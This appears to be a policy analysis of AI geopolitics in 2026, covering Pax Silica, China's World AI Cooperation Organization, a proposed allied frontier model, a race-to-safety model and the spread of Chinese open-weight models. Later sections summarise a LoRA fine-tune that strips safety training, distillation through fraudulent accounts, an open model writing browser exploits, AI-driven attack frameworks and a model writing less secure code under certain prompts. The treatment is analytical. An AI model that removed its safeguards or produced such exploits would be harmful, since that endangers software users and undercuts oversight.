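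The statement on AI opportunity supports "pro-innovation" regulation, joint research and cross-border investment, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Signatories also agree to widen access to computing power and to explore exporting AI systems together. Like the declaration, the statement does not oblige anyone to supply anything.

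### An inner group of ten

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a further document, the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the original seven members plus India, Qatar and the UAE (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Neither the EU, which had joined five months earlier, nor Kazakhstan was among them.

According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the ten signatories will set up five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in strategic sectors, supply-chain security, investment hubs and resilient infrastructure. They also agree that the "sensitive technologies" needing protection include software, components and know-how whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. The agreement is not a treaty and imposes no trade bans.

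The San Francisco Declaration moves Pax Silica closer to what China says it is. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the ten signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and of blockading the AI supply chain. The blockade charge is exaggerated for now, since the declaration doesn't block anything. But if the working groups agree on common export rules, members will have to turn away some Chinese customers, and India and the Emirates will find it harder to keep good relations with both the United States and China.

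### What China's organisation is for

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 but did not win formal approval for it that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the organisation's purposes are to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair".

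Three days after the signing, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described the organisation's planned work in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The priority is to help developing countries use AI, through training, technical cooperation and joint research. The organisation will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects. Lastly, it will support the UN's role in governing AI, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement.

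Helberg wants Pax Silica to offer an alternative to that compact. According to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026), he objects to the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty", which he expects to make countries duplicate one another's investments, and prefers "innovation sovereignty". Both clubs thus use the language of sovereignty to recruit states that depend on others for their AI.

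The Chinese organisation has the stronger legal basis of the two because it rests on an agreement that governments ratify. The agreement seems to require little of them. Xinhua says that joining does not affect a country's cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. Xinhua also says that the agreement covers decision procedures, but describes them only in terms of sovereign equality and consultation. It is therefore unclear whether members vote, whether they need consensus and whether China has any special power as host.

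Eight more countries signed the agreement at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily (2026). Yicai (2026) reported that on 9 November a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify and that there were now 38 founding members. He was still talking about getting the organisation running, so it has no results to judge yet.

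### Where the excluded powers stand

| | Pax Silica declaration | San Francisco Declaration | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has not signed | Has not signed | Signed 16 July 2026 |
| India | Signed February 2026 | Signed | Not among the named founders |
| Emirates | Signed January 2026 | Signed | Not among the named founders |
| Saudi Arabia | Not among the 24 signatories of June 2026 | Has not signed | Not among the named founders |
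| Qatar | Signed January 2026 | Signed | Not among the named founders |
| EU | Signed 23 June 2026 | Has not signed | Not among the named founders |
| Kazakhstan | Signed 25 June 2026 | Has not signed | Signed 16 July 2026 |

Kazakhstan belongs to both clubs. The same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed for Pax Silica in Washington and, three weeks later, for the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) says the country wants investment, technology transfer, data centres and factories from the American side, so that it can process its minerals instead of exporting them raw. ANKASAM's *From Critical Minerals to Artificial Intelligence*, a Turkish analysis, sees this as part of the country's habit of spreading its partnerships between West and East. Joining both clubs is the simplest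 form of hedging, and Kazakhstan gave up very little to do it because neither club forbids its members to join the other.

Other countries may belong to both groups. The Chinese foreign ministry, Fudan University and Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) together name 19 of the 38 founders, including China, and Kazakhstan is the only one of these in Pax Silica. Reuters counts ten African states among the original signatories, but Pax Silica had no African members in June, so any further overlap is most likely among the seven or eight Asian founders that these sources don't name. However, China would probably have publicised an Emirati or Indian signature, since either would have been a diplomatic success.

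### How far the world has split

Only one country is known to belong to both clubs, but this is weak evidence of two blocs because both clubs are small. Leaving out the United States, China and the EU, Pax Silica had 22 member states in June, and the Chinese organisation has 18 other named founders. If each club's members had been drawn at random from the remaining 191 UN members, about two countries would appear on both lists, so an overlap of one is well within the range of chance.

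For Pax Silica, Washington has mostly recruited states that supply something to the AI industry, such as Dutch chip machines, Chilean minerals, Gulf capital or passage through Panama. For the World AI Cooperation Organization, Beijing has mostly recruited developing countries that need help to use AI at all. The clubs are therefore largely not competing for the same members. A poor country with no minerals or factories of interest to Pax Silica may have joined the Chinese organisation simply because it had no other invitation.

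The two clubs do compete in a few regions. Singapore and the Philippines were the only Southeast Asian members of Pax Silica in June, according to Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (2026). Laos and Indonesia signed on to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July, and Vietnam and Brunei followed two weeks later. In Latin America, Argentina and Chile chose Pax Silica, while Brazil chose WAICO. Serbia and Georgia, both candidates to join the EU, signed with China weeks after the EU had signed with the United States.

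Of the excluded powers in this comparison, only Russia has joined China's club, and it was unlikely to be invited to the American one. Saudi Arabia belongs to neither, although it wants American chips as much as the Emirates do. India has signed everything Washington has offered, yet it runs Chinese models and brokered a declaration in New Delhi that both rivals could accept. Membership is therefore a poor guide to whose technology a country uses. The split is much sharper in advanced chips, where access depends on American licences.

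### What membership bought

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, with no exception for Pax Silica members. Britain, Japan and India lost access along with non-members. The EU and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica while the ban was still in force.

At the summit, Helberg said governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). He did not answer the newspaper's questions about Anthropic. A State Department representative told the newspaper that US technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica was built on that understanding. For members, this means Washington sees no conflict between cutting off its partners and maintaining the partnership.

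Access to Anthropic's restricted cyber model didn't depend on membership in Pax Silica either. The wider Glasswing programme of early June reportedly included Canada and France, which had not signed, as well as the signatories India and Japan.

A rule separate from Pax Silica gave the Emirates relief from chip licences in July. Qatar, which had joined Pax Silica in the same month as the Emirates, received nothing comparable. Membership was therefore not enough to win easier access to chips, though it may have helped the Emirates make its case. G42 had announced an assurance framework for what Middle East AI News calls Pax Silica's "compliance demands". The declaration contains no such demands, so the framework was presumably meant for the American officials who grant licences.

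Pax Silica's concrete projects so far are modest. Panama is to receive $50 million for Pax Pass, a system to check and speed up shipments of AI goods through the country. Stanford University is to help develop a course in advanced manufacturing. The Philippines has set aside 4,000 acres for an industrial zone. These projects could be worth having, particularly for Panama and the Philippines, but none will soon give any country more computing power.

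Cytera's *Pax Silica*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, quotes Pablo Chavez of another Washington think tank, who describes the American approach as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." Cytera thinks the initiative could still become useful if it defined who qualifies as a partner, what partners must do and which projects they will carry out together.

Joining makes more sense as a hedge against future limits on access. If Washington later rations its best models, it will have to decide who comes first, and a government that has spent a year in the working groups may be better placed than one that has not. Membership demands little today, but it would demand more if the San Francisco working groups produced real restrictions on trade with China.

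China's offer is easier to deliver, because training courses and technical advice need few chips. But the most useful thing China gives other countries is its open-weight models, which anyone can download without joining its organisation. The organisation can help members use these models, and it gives governments that Washington ignores a place to be heard. It can hardly promise members advanced chips, which are scarce in China too.

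### What the clubs do about safety

Neither club has set limits on dangerous models or required that they be tested. The Pax Silica declaration mentions "trustworthy systems" once, in a sentence about security and prosperity. Helberg told the June summit that he views danger "in a practical way", as threats to infrastructure and cybersecurity. The statement on AI opportunity supports "pro-innovation" regulation, which also gives companies an argument against strict safety rules. That is presumably one reason the EU insisted on its freedom to regulate.

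The San Francisco group's plan to prevent illicit transfers and unauthorised access is the work most relevant to safety. Its definition of sensitive technology seems broad enough to cover a frontier model's parameters. If the ten countries protect their data centres better against theft, fewer criminals and hostile states will get hold of dangerous models. However, better security would not help with a model that misbehaves in its owner's hands or that its developer chooses to publish.

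The Chinese organisation's stated purposes include safety, but Xinhua's account of its planned work includes no testing, incident reporting or inspections. The Shanghai conference that followed the signing produced an International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), but the organisation has yet to show what it will do with the plan. Its promise to avoid unnecessary constraints, which probably helped to attract its 38 founders, will make it harder for them to agree on any binding rule.

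Each club also lacks the member that a serious safety agreement would need most. China is outside Pax Silica, which exists largely to reduce dependence on China, and the United States is outside the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Kazakhstan can attend both clubs' meetings, but it has no frontier developer and little power to bring the two together.

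## The proposal that allied democracies build a frontier model together

Allied democracies could build a frontier model together instead of relying on either club for access. Days after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, worked out what they would need and put the cost at about $500 billion over four years.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, doesn't expect allied democracies to build a frontier model together. He thinks the project makes sense only if the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and the United States is too unpredictable to rely on for access to them.

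### Members, control and ownership

Leicht's core group is the EU, Canada and Australia. Europe would bring most of the money and Canada many of the researchers, while Canada and Australia would be attractive places for data centres. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but he doubts they would reliably join, since they depend on American security guarantees. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access at a lower level than members, without full voting rights.

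The developer would work like a private company, with about seven founders in charge of the research. Each member government would appoint a "project czar" of roughly ministerial rank. The czars' teams would handle all dealings between the developer and the governments, and warn each side when it was about to do something the other would not accept.

Member governments would provide most of the money and own the company, much as European governments once did with Airbus. They could not withdraw their money early, so a country that left would lose its stake. The model would go first to member governments and to private users with high security needs. Leicht thinks members might then have to push their own businesses to use it even where American models were available.

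The proposal doesn't specify how members would weight their votes, or who would decide if one government wanted to use the model for weapons and another objected. Members would probably find these questions harder to settle than where to put the offices.

### What $500 billion would buy

| Item | Leicht's estimate ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia chips of the Blackwell generation, installed in data centres | 275–300 |
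| Subsidies and payments to limit opposition from voters and industry | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computing power and existing public supercomputers, for an early start | 25 |
| Useful parts of existing AI companies, such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere | 25 |
| Electricity, grid improvements and power plants | 13 |
| American AI coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht warns that his computing figures could be off by a lot, though he thinks they have the right order of magnitude. The project would need 750,000 chips a year, 50% more than the Emirates could have imported under the 2025 draft agreement. He expects the chips to draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, slightly more than the whole campus planned in Abu Dhabi. If each chip drew as much power as Just Security assumed for that campus, the total would be about 8.6 gigawatts.

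To find that much electricity quickly, he would spread the data centres across countries with power to spare. He suggests renewable energy in Australia, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal, nuclear power in France and Finland, and former industrial zones in Germany that still have strong grid connections. His budget for this looks low, because it includes $3 billion for electricity, which at $60 per megawatt-hour would supply 5.5 gigawatts for only about a year.

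The staff budget is high because the project would have to hire people away from American laboratories and replace the shares they gave up. These hires would bring techniques that outsiders can't learn from published papers. Leicht allows $40 billion for a technical staff of 3,000, or about $3.3 million per person per year.

The project would cost an average of $125 billion a year. That is about 0.5% of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia, which was roughly $25 trillion in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund. Adding Britain, Japan and South Korea raises combined output to about $35 trillion and lowers the share to 0.35%. Rich countries can afford this. Germany alone set up a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025, to be spent over 12 years. But the EU's common budget is only about 1% of its output, so the project would take around half of that budget unless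 national governments paid directly.

American companies are spending far more. In its securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is 1.8 times the project's four-year budget, although the commitments may cover a longer period. Brookings (2026) concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match the spending of the largest American technology companies. The project's $125 billion a year is less than a fifth of what five of those companies will probably invest in 2026.

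Leicht based his computing budget on what one major American laboratory had scheduled in June. If Anthropic's commitments are now the standard, $300 billion is probably too little, even though much of Anthropic's computing will serve paying customers that the project would not have at first. In a 19 June interview with Reed (2026), Leicht estimated that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. At that rate, the project would already cost $600 billion.

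### Why Leicht moved from importing to building

Before the June order, Leicht argued in *Import Imperatives* that countries other than the United States and China could not build frontier AI and should import it. He wrote that they were behind in money, energy, chips and talent, and had no large AI business whose revenue could pay for the next model. Even their most ambitious plans would only match American capacity of the year before. He also doubted that a new technique would let them avoid the expense, because finding one takes a lot of computing power too.

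He therefore wanted governments to negotiate long-term agreements with American developers instead of leaving companies to rely on ordinary subscriptions. Being able to switch suppliers would protect a country from price rises, and buying from data centres in several places would help in a shortage. In case access was cut off completely, he recommended secure domestic data centres for national security work and a weaker allied model, such as Mistral's, as a shared fallback.

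Leicht had called a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. In June Washington cut off foreign users of two models, and in his view it barely considered the effect on allies. He concluded that the prospect of damage to American interests would not reliably restrain the government. He had been moving toward this view for some time, and a 13 May post on his blog, *Threading the Needle*, predicted that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective".

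His view of the difficulty changed much less. He had said these countries could not build a frontier model, and he now says they could, but that it would cost more than their governments will spend. He still thinks access deals are the best strategy for now. He wrote *The Moonshot* before the ban ended. The ban lasted 18 days, which weakens the case for spending $500 billion, though the later delays in foreign access to Mythos support his worry about the most sensitive models.

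### Adoption, bargaining and a cheaper shared model

In February, Leicht and Ball argued that middle powers should compete at putting frontier AI to use. Many have much room to improve. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. The government aims to raise that to 60% by 2034.

Being a few months behind the frontier may also matter little in much of the economy. Leicht gave Reed the example of a new material that takes 24 months to reach production. A European company that learned of it three months after an American one would lose little. The delay would matter more if AI also sped up factories and testing, because the leader could then start each round of improvement earlier.

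Adopting AI costs much less than building a frontier model, but a country that relies on AI throughout its economy would suffer more if its access were cut off. Supporters of bargaining want to reduce that risk by offering the United States help with its supply chain in exchange for guaranteed access. Leicht prefers this to building a frontier model. American companies would develop the models, while allies would host data centres and supply parts and advanced manufacturing.

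In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes that the allies pool their chokepoints before they consider building anything. They might combine Dutch chip machines, South Korean memory, Japanese chip-making equipment and Canadian and Norwegian energy. A group would have more ways to respond than the Netherlands alone if Washington retaliated in defence, finance or trade. It would face the same risk of defections as the $500 billion project, but would lose far less if it broke up. If it held together and still failed to win access, its members could build a model.

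This order seems better, though it has two drawbacks. By Leicht's rule, a year of negotiation would add $200 billion to the cost of the later project. The negotiations might also use up the threat needed to protect the project, since American buyers would start looking for other suppliers.

Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a cheaper, open shared model that stays one or two steps behind the frontier and keeps the market competitive. Leicht doubts that such a model solves the main problem. If Washington hides its best systems, developers of a follower model can neither copy them nor learn much from them, and if it sells them freely, buying them is cheaper than building one. But many situations fall between those two cases. A good follower model would give some protection to a state that can buy American models but fears price rises or a short ban, and Leicht himself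 would encourage follower models that don't need a huge public project.

### Chips, defections and delay

The project's weakest point is its dependence on American chips. A government that cut foreigners off from Fable 5 because it feared misuse would have little reason to help them build an equivalent it couldn't control. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would respond to a US chip cutoff by withholding chipmaking machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory. Nvidia needs these supplies and wants many customers, so it might persuade the administration to leave the project alone.

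The shield would be much weaker without South Korea, one of the countries Leicht doubts would join. Two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, and a halt in their deliveries would affect Nvidia much sooner than a halt in deliveries of Dutch machines. Leicht also assumes Americans would tolerate the project because they didn't expect it to succeed, so it would be most exposed when it began to work. Members could reduce this danger by buying as many chips as possible early on, if Nvidia had them to sell.

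Washington or the laboratories could also withhold coding agents, the AI systems that now do much of a laboratory's work. This would slow the project until it had its own agents. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

American pressure would worsen quarrels between the partners. Washington could offer one member new data centres and an exemption from export controls, and Leicht doubts that Britain, for example, would refuse. It could also threaten tariffs or stop sharing intelligence. When Canada sought closer ties with the EU in September, President Trump responded with threats, which Prime Minister Mark Carney rejected, according to The Irish Times' *Europe and Canada ‘not fair weather allies’, Carney tells European Parliament* (2026). A shared frontier model would probably provoke a stronger reaction. Requiring members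 to commit money they could not withdraw would discourage them from leaving, but governments might refuse to join on those terms.

Even a united group might build its model too late. Leicht hopes for a frontier model about two years after launch, but xAI and Meta have struggled to keep up despite enormous budgets and no foreign government trying to stop them. xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Spending on AI is also rising quickly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an Oxford proposal for a similar partnership, projected that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Five companies alone will probably spend more than twice that in 2026.

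If the model came out six months behind the frontier, it might be no better than the Chinese open-weight models that members could download for free. Members would trust it more, but $500 billion is a lot to pay for greater trust alone.

### Whether a third developer makes the race more dangerous

If the project succeeded, it would add a competitor to a race in which developers may already be cutting corners on safety. The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, *n* teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

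Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team gives up a small amount of safety, *x*, its chance of winning rises by about *x*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *es* to it, so the expected gain is *xes*/*μ*. The lost safety matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *x*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*ne*). If that formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. More teams and more enmity both lead to less safety.

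If every team knows every team's capability, only the capability gap *Δ* between the top two teams matters. The leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, again capped at 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would prefer to cut corners and overtake it. If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*), also capped at 1.

With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster. The numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

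| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 63% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% |

A third team adds risk in all three cases, but it can reduce risk when teams know only their own capability. At *μ* = 1, three teams are slightly safer than two if enmity is below about 0.14, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and so can be more cautious.

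The model treats competing American companies as separate teams, not as one American team. If six developers are already racing and no team knows its own or any other team's capability, adding a seventh reduces safety by at most a seventh, whereas adding a third developer to a race between two can reduce it by a third. The allied project might not increase the number of developers if it absorbed Mistral and Cohere. If everyone can see who is ahead, a developer in third place or lower has no effect. In that version of the model, the project would become dangerous only by getting close to the front, but it would also have to get that close to justify its cost.

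The result rests on strong assumptions: one winner takes everything, teams choose their level of safety only once, and safety always slows them down. It also assumes that teams can't make agreements, share safety research or be punished for recklessness. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), point out that customers, liability law and regulation can all give competing developers reasons to be careful. Naudé and Dimitri, in *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (2020), question the assumption that the number of teams is fixed. They find that when research is expensive and the winner takes everything, only the strongest teams compete, so the number stays small.

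These criticisms make the percentages useless as predictions, but they don't remove the worry about a close race. The project's safety would depend on how its members ran it. Leicht expects it to face less pressure to win customers early, which could leave more time for testing. But governments that had spent $500 billion would be impatient for a frontier model, and an American attempt to stop the project would increase the enmity that makes teams reckless in the theoretical model.

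### Carney's coalition and what it has built

Carney has promoted this kind of cooperation more than any other leader. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026), he proposed at Davos in January 2026 that countries form different coalitions for different issues, an approach he called "variable geometry", so that they need not choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). In February, Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to cooperate on computing power, research and talent. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentions no budget for it.

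Canada's June strategy comes closest to Leicht's idea. The government argues that democracies should pool "research, talent, compute and procurement power" to offer an alternative to the dominant companies, in a passage quoted in AM 920 The Answer's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used*. Carney said that month that the combined economy of Canada and the EU was similar in size to that of the United States, and that middle powers should not compete for Washington's favour (Fortune, 2026).

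But he has kept the American option open. At the G7 summit a few days later, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but the meeting produced nothing binding, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

In late October Canada and the EU launched an Alliance for the Future. Canada joined the EU's supercomputing programme, which gives Canadian researchers access to the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). JUPITER is useful for research but much smaller than a frontier developer needs. In their *Joint Statement* (2026), Canada and the EU also promised to work together on cloud services, computing power, data and models.

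Canada's largest investment in a model developer is in a domestic company, Cohere. On 29 October Carney committed up to C$1.6 billion for a stake in it. If members of Leicht's core group paid in proportion to their output, Canada would owe about US$11 billion a year, roughly ten times the value of that stake. Under the conditions in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and commit C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure in the country by 2030.

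These conditions make sense for Canadian taxpayers, but they would make it harder to merge Cohere into a company owned by several governments. In November Canada also signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, alongside other countries and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026). None of these steps commits money to a shared frontier model.

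## Chinese open-weight models and the spread of AI capability

The allied coalitions have no frontier model to share, but any government can already download a strong Chinese model for free. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its rival Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3. Criminals can download both models as easily as governments can. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges both capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

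### What a downloaded copy gives a state

A ministry that stores a model's parameters on its own computers can keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. Users' questions can stay in the country, and local engineers can retrain the model on local languages. In November 2025, AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen, after using American models for earlier versions.

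Many useful models run on hardware that governments already own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Kimi K3 needs much more memory. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Using 24 chips might leave enough room for users' requests. At ₹115 per chip per hour, the average price in India's subsidised programme, they would cost about $29 an hour. A ministry could easily afford that, though serving a whole country would take far more chips.

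### What a downloaded copy leaves dependent

The state still needs chips to serve more users, and most good chips are American. It also has to maintain the model. Somebody must supply information about events after the model's training, and the state must find and fix flaws itself or wait for the developer to publish a new version. Retraining can improve the model's Tamil or its handling of tax law, but it can't make the model as capable as next year's version, so the state depends on the developer's willingness to keep publishing.

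A copy also inherits choices the developer made in training. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe security flaws in 19% of tests, and in 27% when the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. A foreign ministry could run the model on its own servers for years without noticing such a pattern, because it would have to suspect the pattern to test for it.

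### How far open-weight models are behind

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's score. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 passed several of its scores 4.3 months later. The method works well only if testers have run all the main models on the same benchmarks, which they often haven't.

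Epoch AI's estimates give a gap of three to seven months, depending on the skill.

| What Epoch AI measured | Date of estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability, on the Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking and cyber defence, on the Cyber ECI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

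The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests. Epoch AI put the average gap in the first months of 2026 at 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That estimate predates Fable 5 and Kimi K3. The longer gaps in the table are for narrower skills, so they don't show that open-weight models are falling further behind in general.

The gap matters most in cyber defence. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, anyone should be able to download an equivalent around the end of the year, and the restriction would have given defenders roughly half a year to repair their software.

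### Who uses Chinese models

According to Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues in *Beyond DeepSeek*, Chinese laboratories turned to open-weight models after two shocks in late 2022, Washington's restrictions on chip sales and OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, attributes the models' spread abroad to permissive licences and low prices. The cheapest of these models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less than GPT-5.2 in July 2026, according to the investor Tunguz.

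Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share by country in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026).

| Country | DeepSeek's estimated market share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Iran | 25% |
| Syria | 23% |
| Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger | 11–14% |

DeepSeek's market share outside China is highest in countries where American companies offer little or nothing, so it reflects a lack of alternatives more than preference. A high share also doesn't make a country independent, since DeepSeek can cut off anyone who uses its own app.

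Downloads are a better sign of independent use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that models from Chinese developers made up about 17% of model downloads from the platform Hugging Face over a year, slightly more than models from American developers. But one company's automated systems may download the same model thousands of times, and a download doesn't show where the model runs.

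New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy* points out that Chinese companies don't need an office in a country for their models to spread there. Emirati and Russian developers have built on Qwen, and the American company Airbnb relies heavily on it for customer service.

### How distillation narrows the gap

To distil a stronger model, a developer might send it a million programming problems, keep the solutions that pass a check and train its own model to produce similar ones. The developer then avoids much of the trial and error that went into building the stronger model.

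In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to attribute its rivals' progress to copying. Even if its figures are right, they suggest that distillation replaces only part of the work and that the Chinese companies still had to do the main training themselves. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or less than 0.3% of what Sarvam used for the main training of its 105B model.

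To limit distillation, American developers check customers' identities, warn one another about suspicious patterns and look for accounts that send large numbers of similar requests. Some show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, because the full version is better training material. These measures make distillation harder but probably can't stop it. An honest company testing its software may also send many similar requests, and resellers can spread a copier's traffic over thousands of accounts.

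A developer can stop outsiders from collecting a model's answers by keeping the model from the public. This may be one reason open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. Withholding a model also keeps excluded powers from using it for defence.

### Why a release is permanent

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, block such requests with a second system, keep records and close accounts. If it publishes the model's parameters, only the trained refusals remain, and users can remove those too. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one GPU and less than $200 to retrain Meta's model until it refused fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in their tests. Developers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove, but the law firm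 Baker McKenzie still lists removal among the main risks of open models.

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can withdraw the official download, but it can't delete other people's copies. Epoch AI demonstrated one such ability in GLM-5.3 in October 2026. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to identify the flaws and write attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, which is more realistic than trying to recall GLM-5.3.

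Washington has not tried to prevent such releases. The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing new models is voluntary and explicitly exempts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A lobbyist told Axios that the framework was never suited to dealing with Kimi K3 or Qwen.

### What attackers did in the autumn of 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November 2026. It reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through the steps of an attack. Security teams originally developed them to test their own defences. The NCSC largely attributed the lower cost of attacks to the wide availability of these programs, "combined with cheap, capable open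 models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to closed models without permission.

The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the programs' tools offered nothing beyond what a typical attacker has. The programs helped because they worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and learned from failed attempts. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The attacks were also easy to detect because they were noisy, although later programs may be stealthier.

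The best known of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The NCSC's account is good evidence that AI makes ordinary attacks easier to carry out. It is weaker evidence against open-weight models in particular, because the NCSC doesn't say how many attackers used them, how many used resold access to closed models, or which country's models were involved. But nobody can cut off an attacker who has downloaded a model, whereas a company can close a reseller's accounts once it finds them.

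More original attacks may follow. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. If these were closed models and the present gap holds, an open-weight model could match them by summer 2027.

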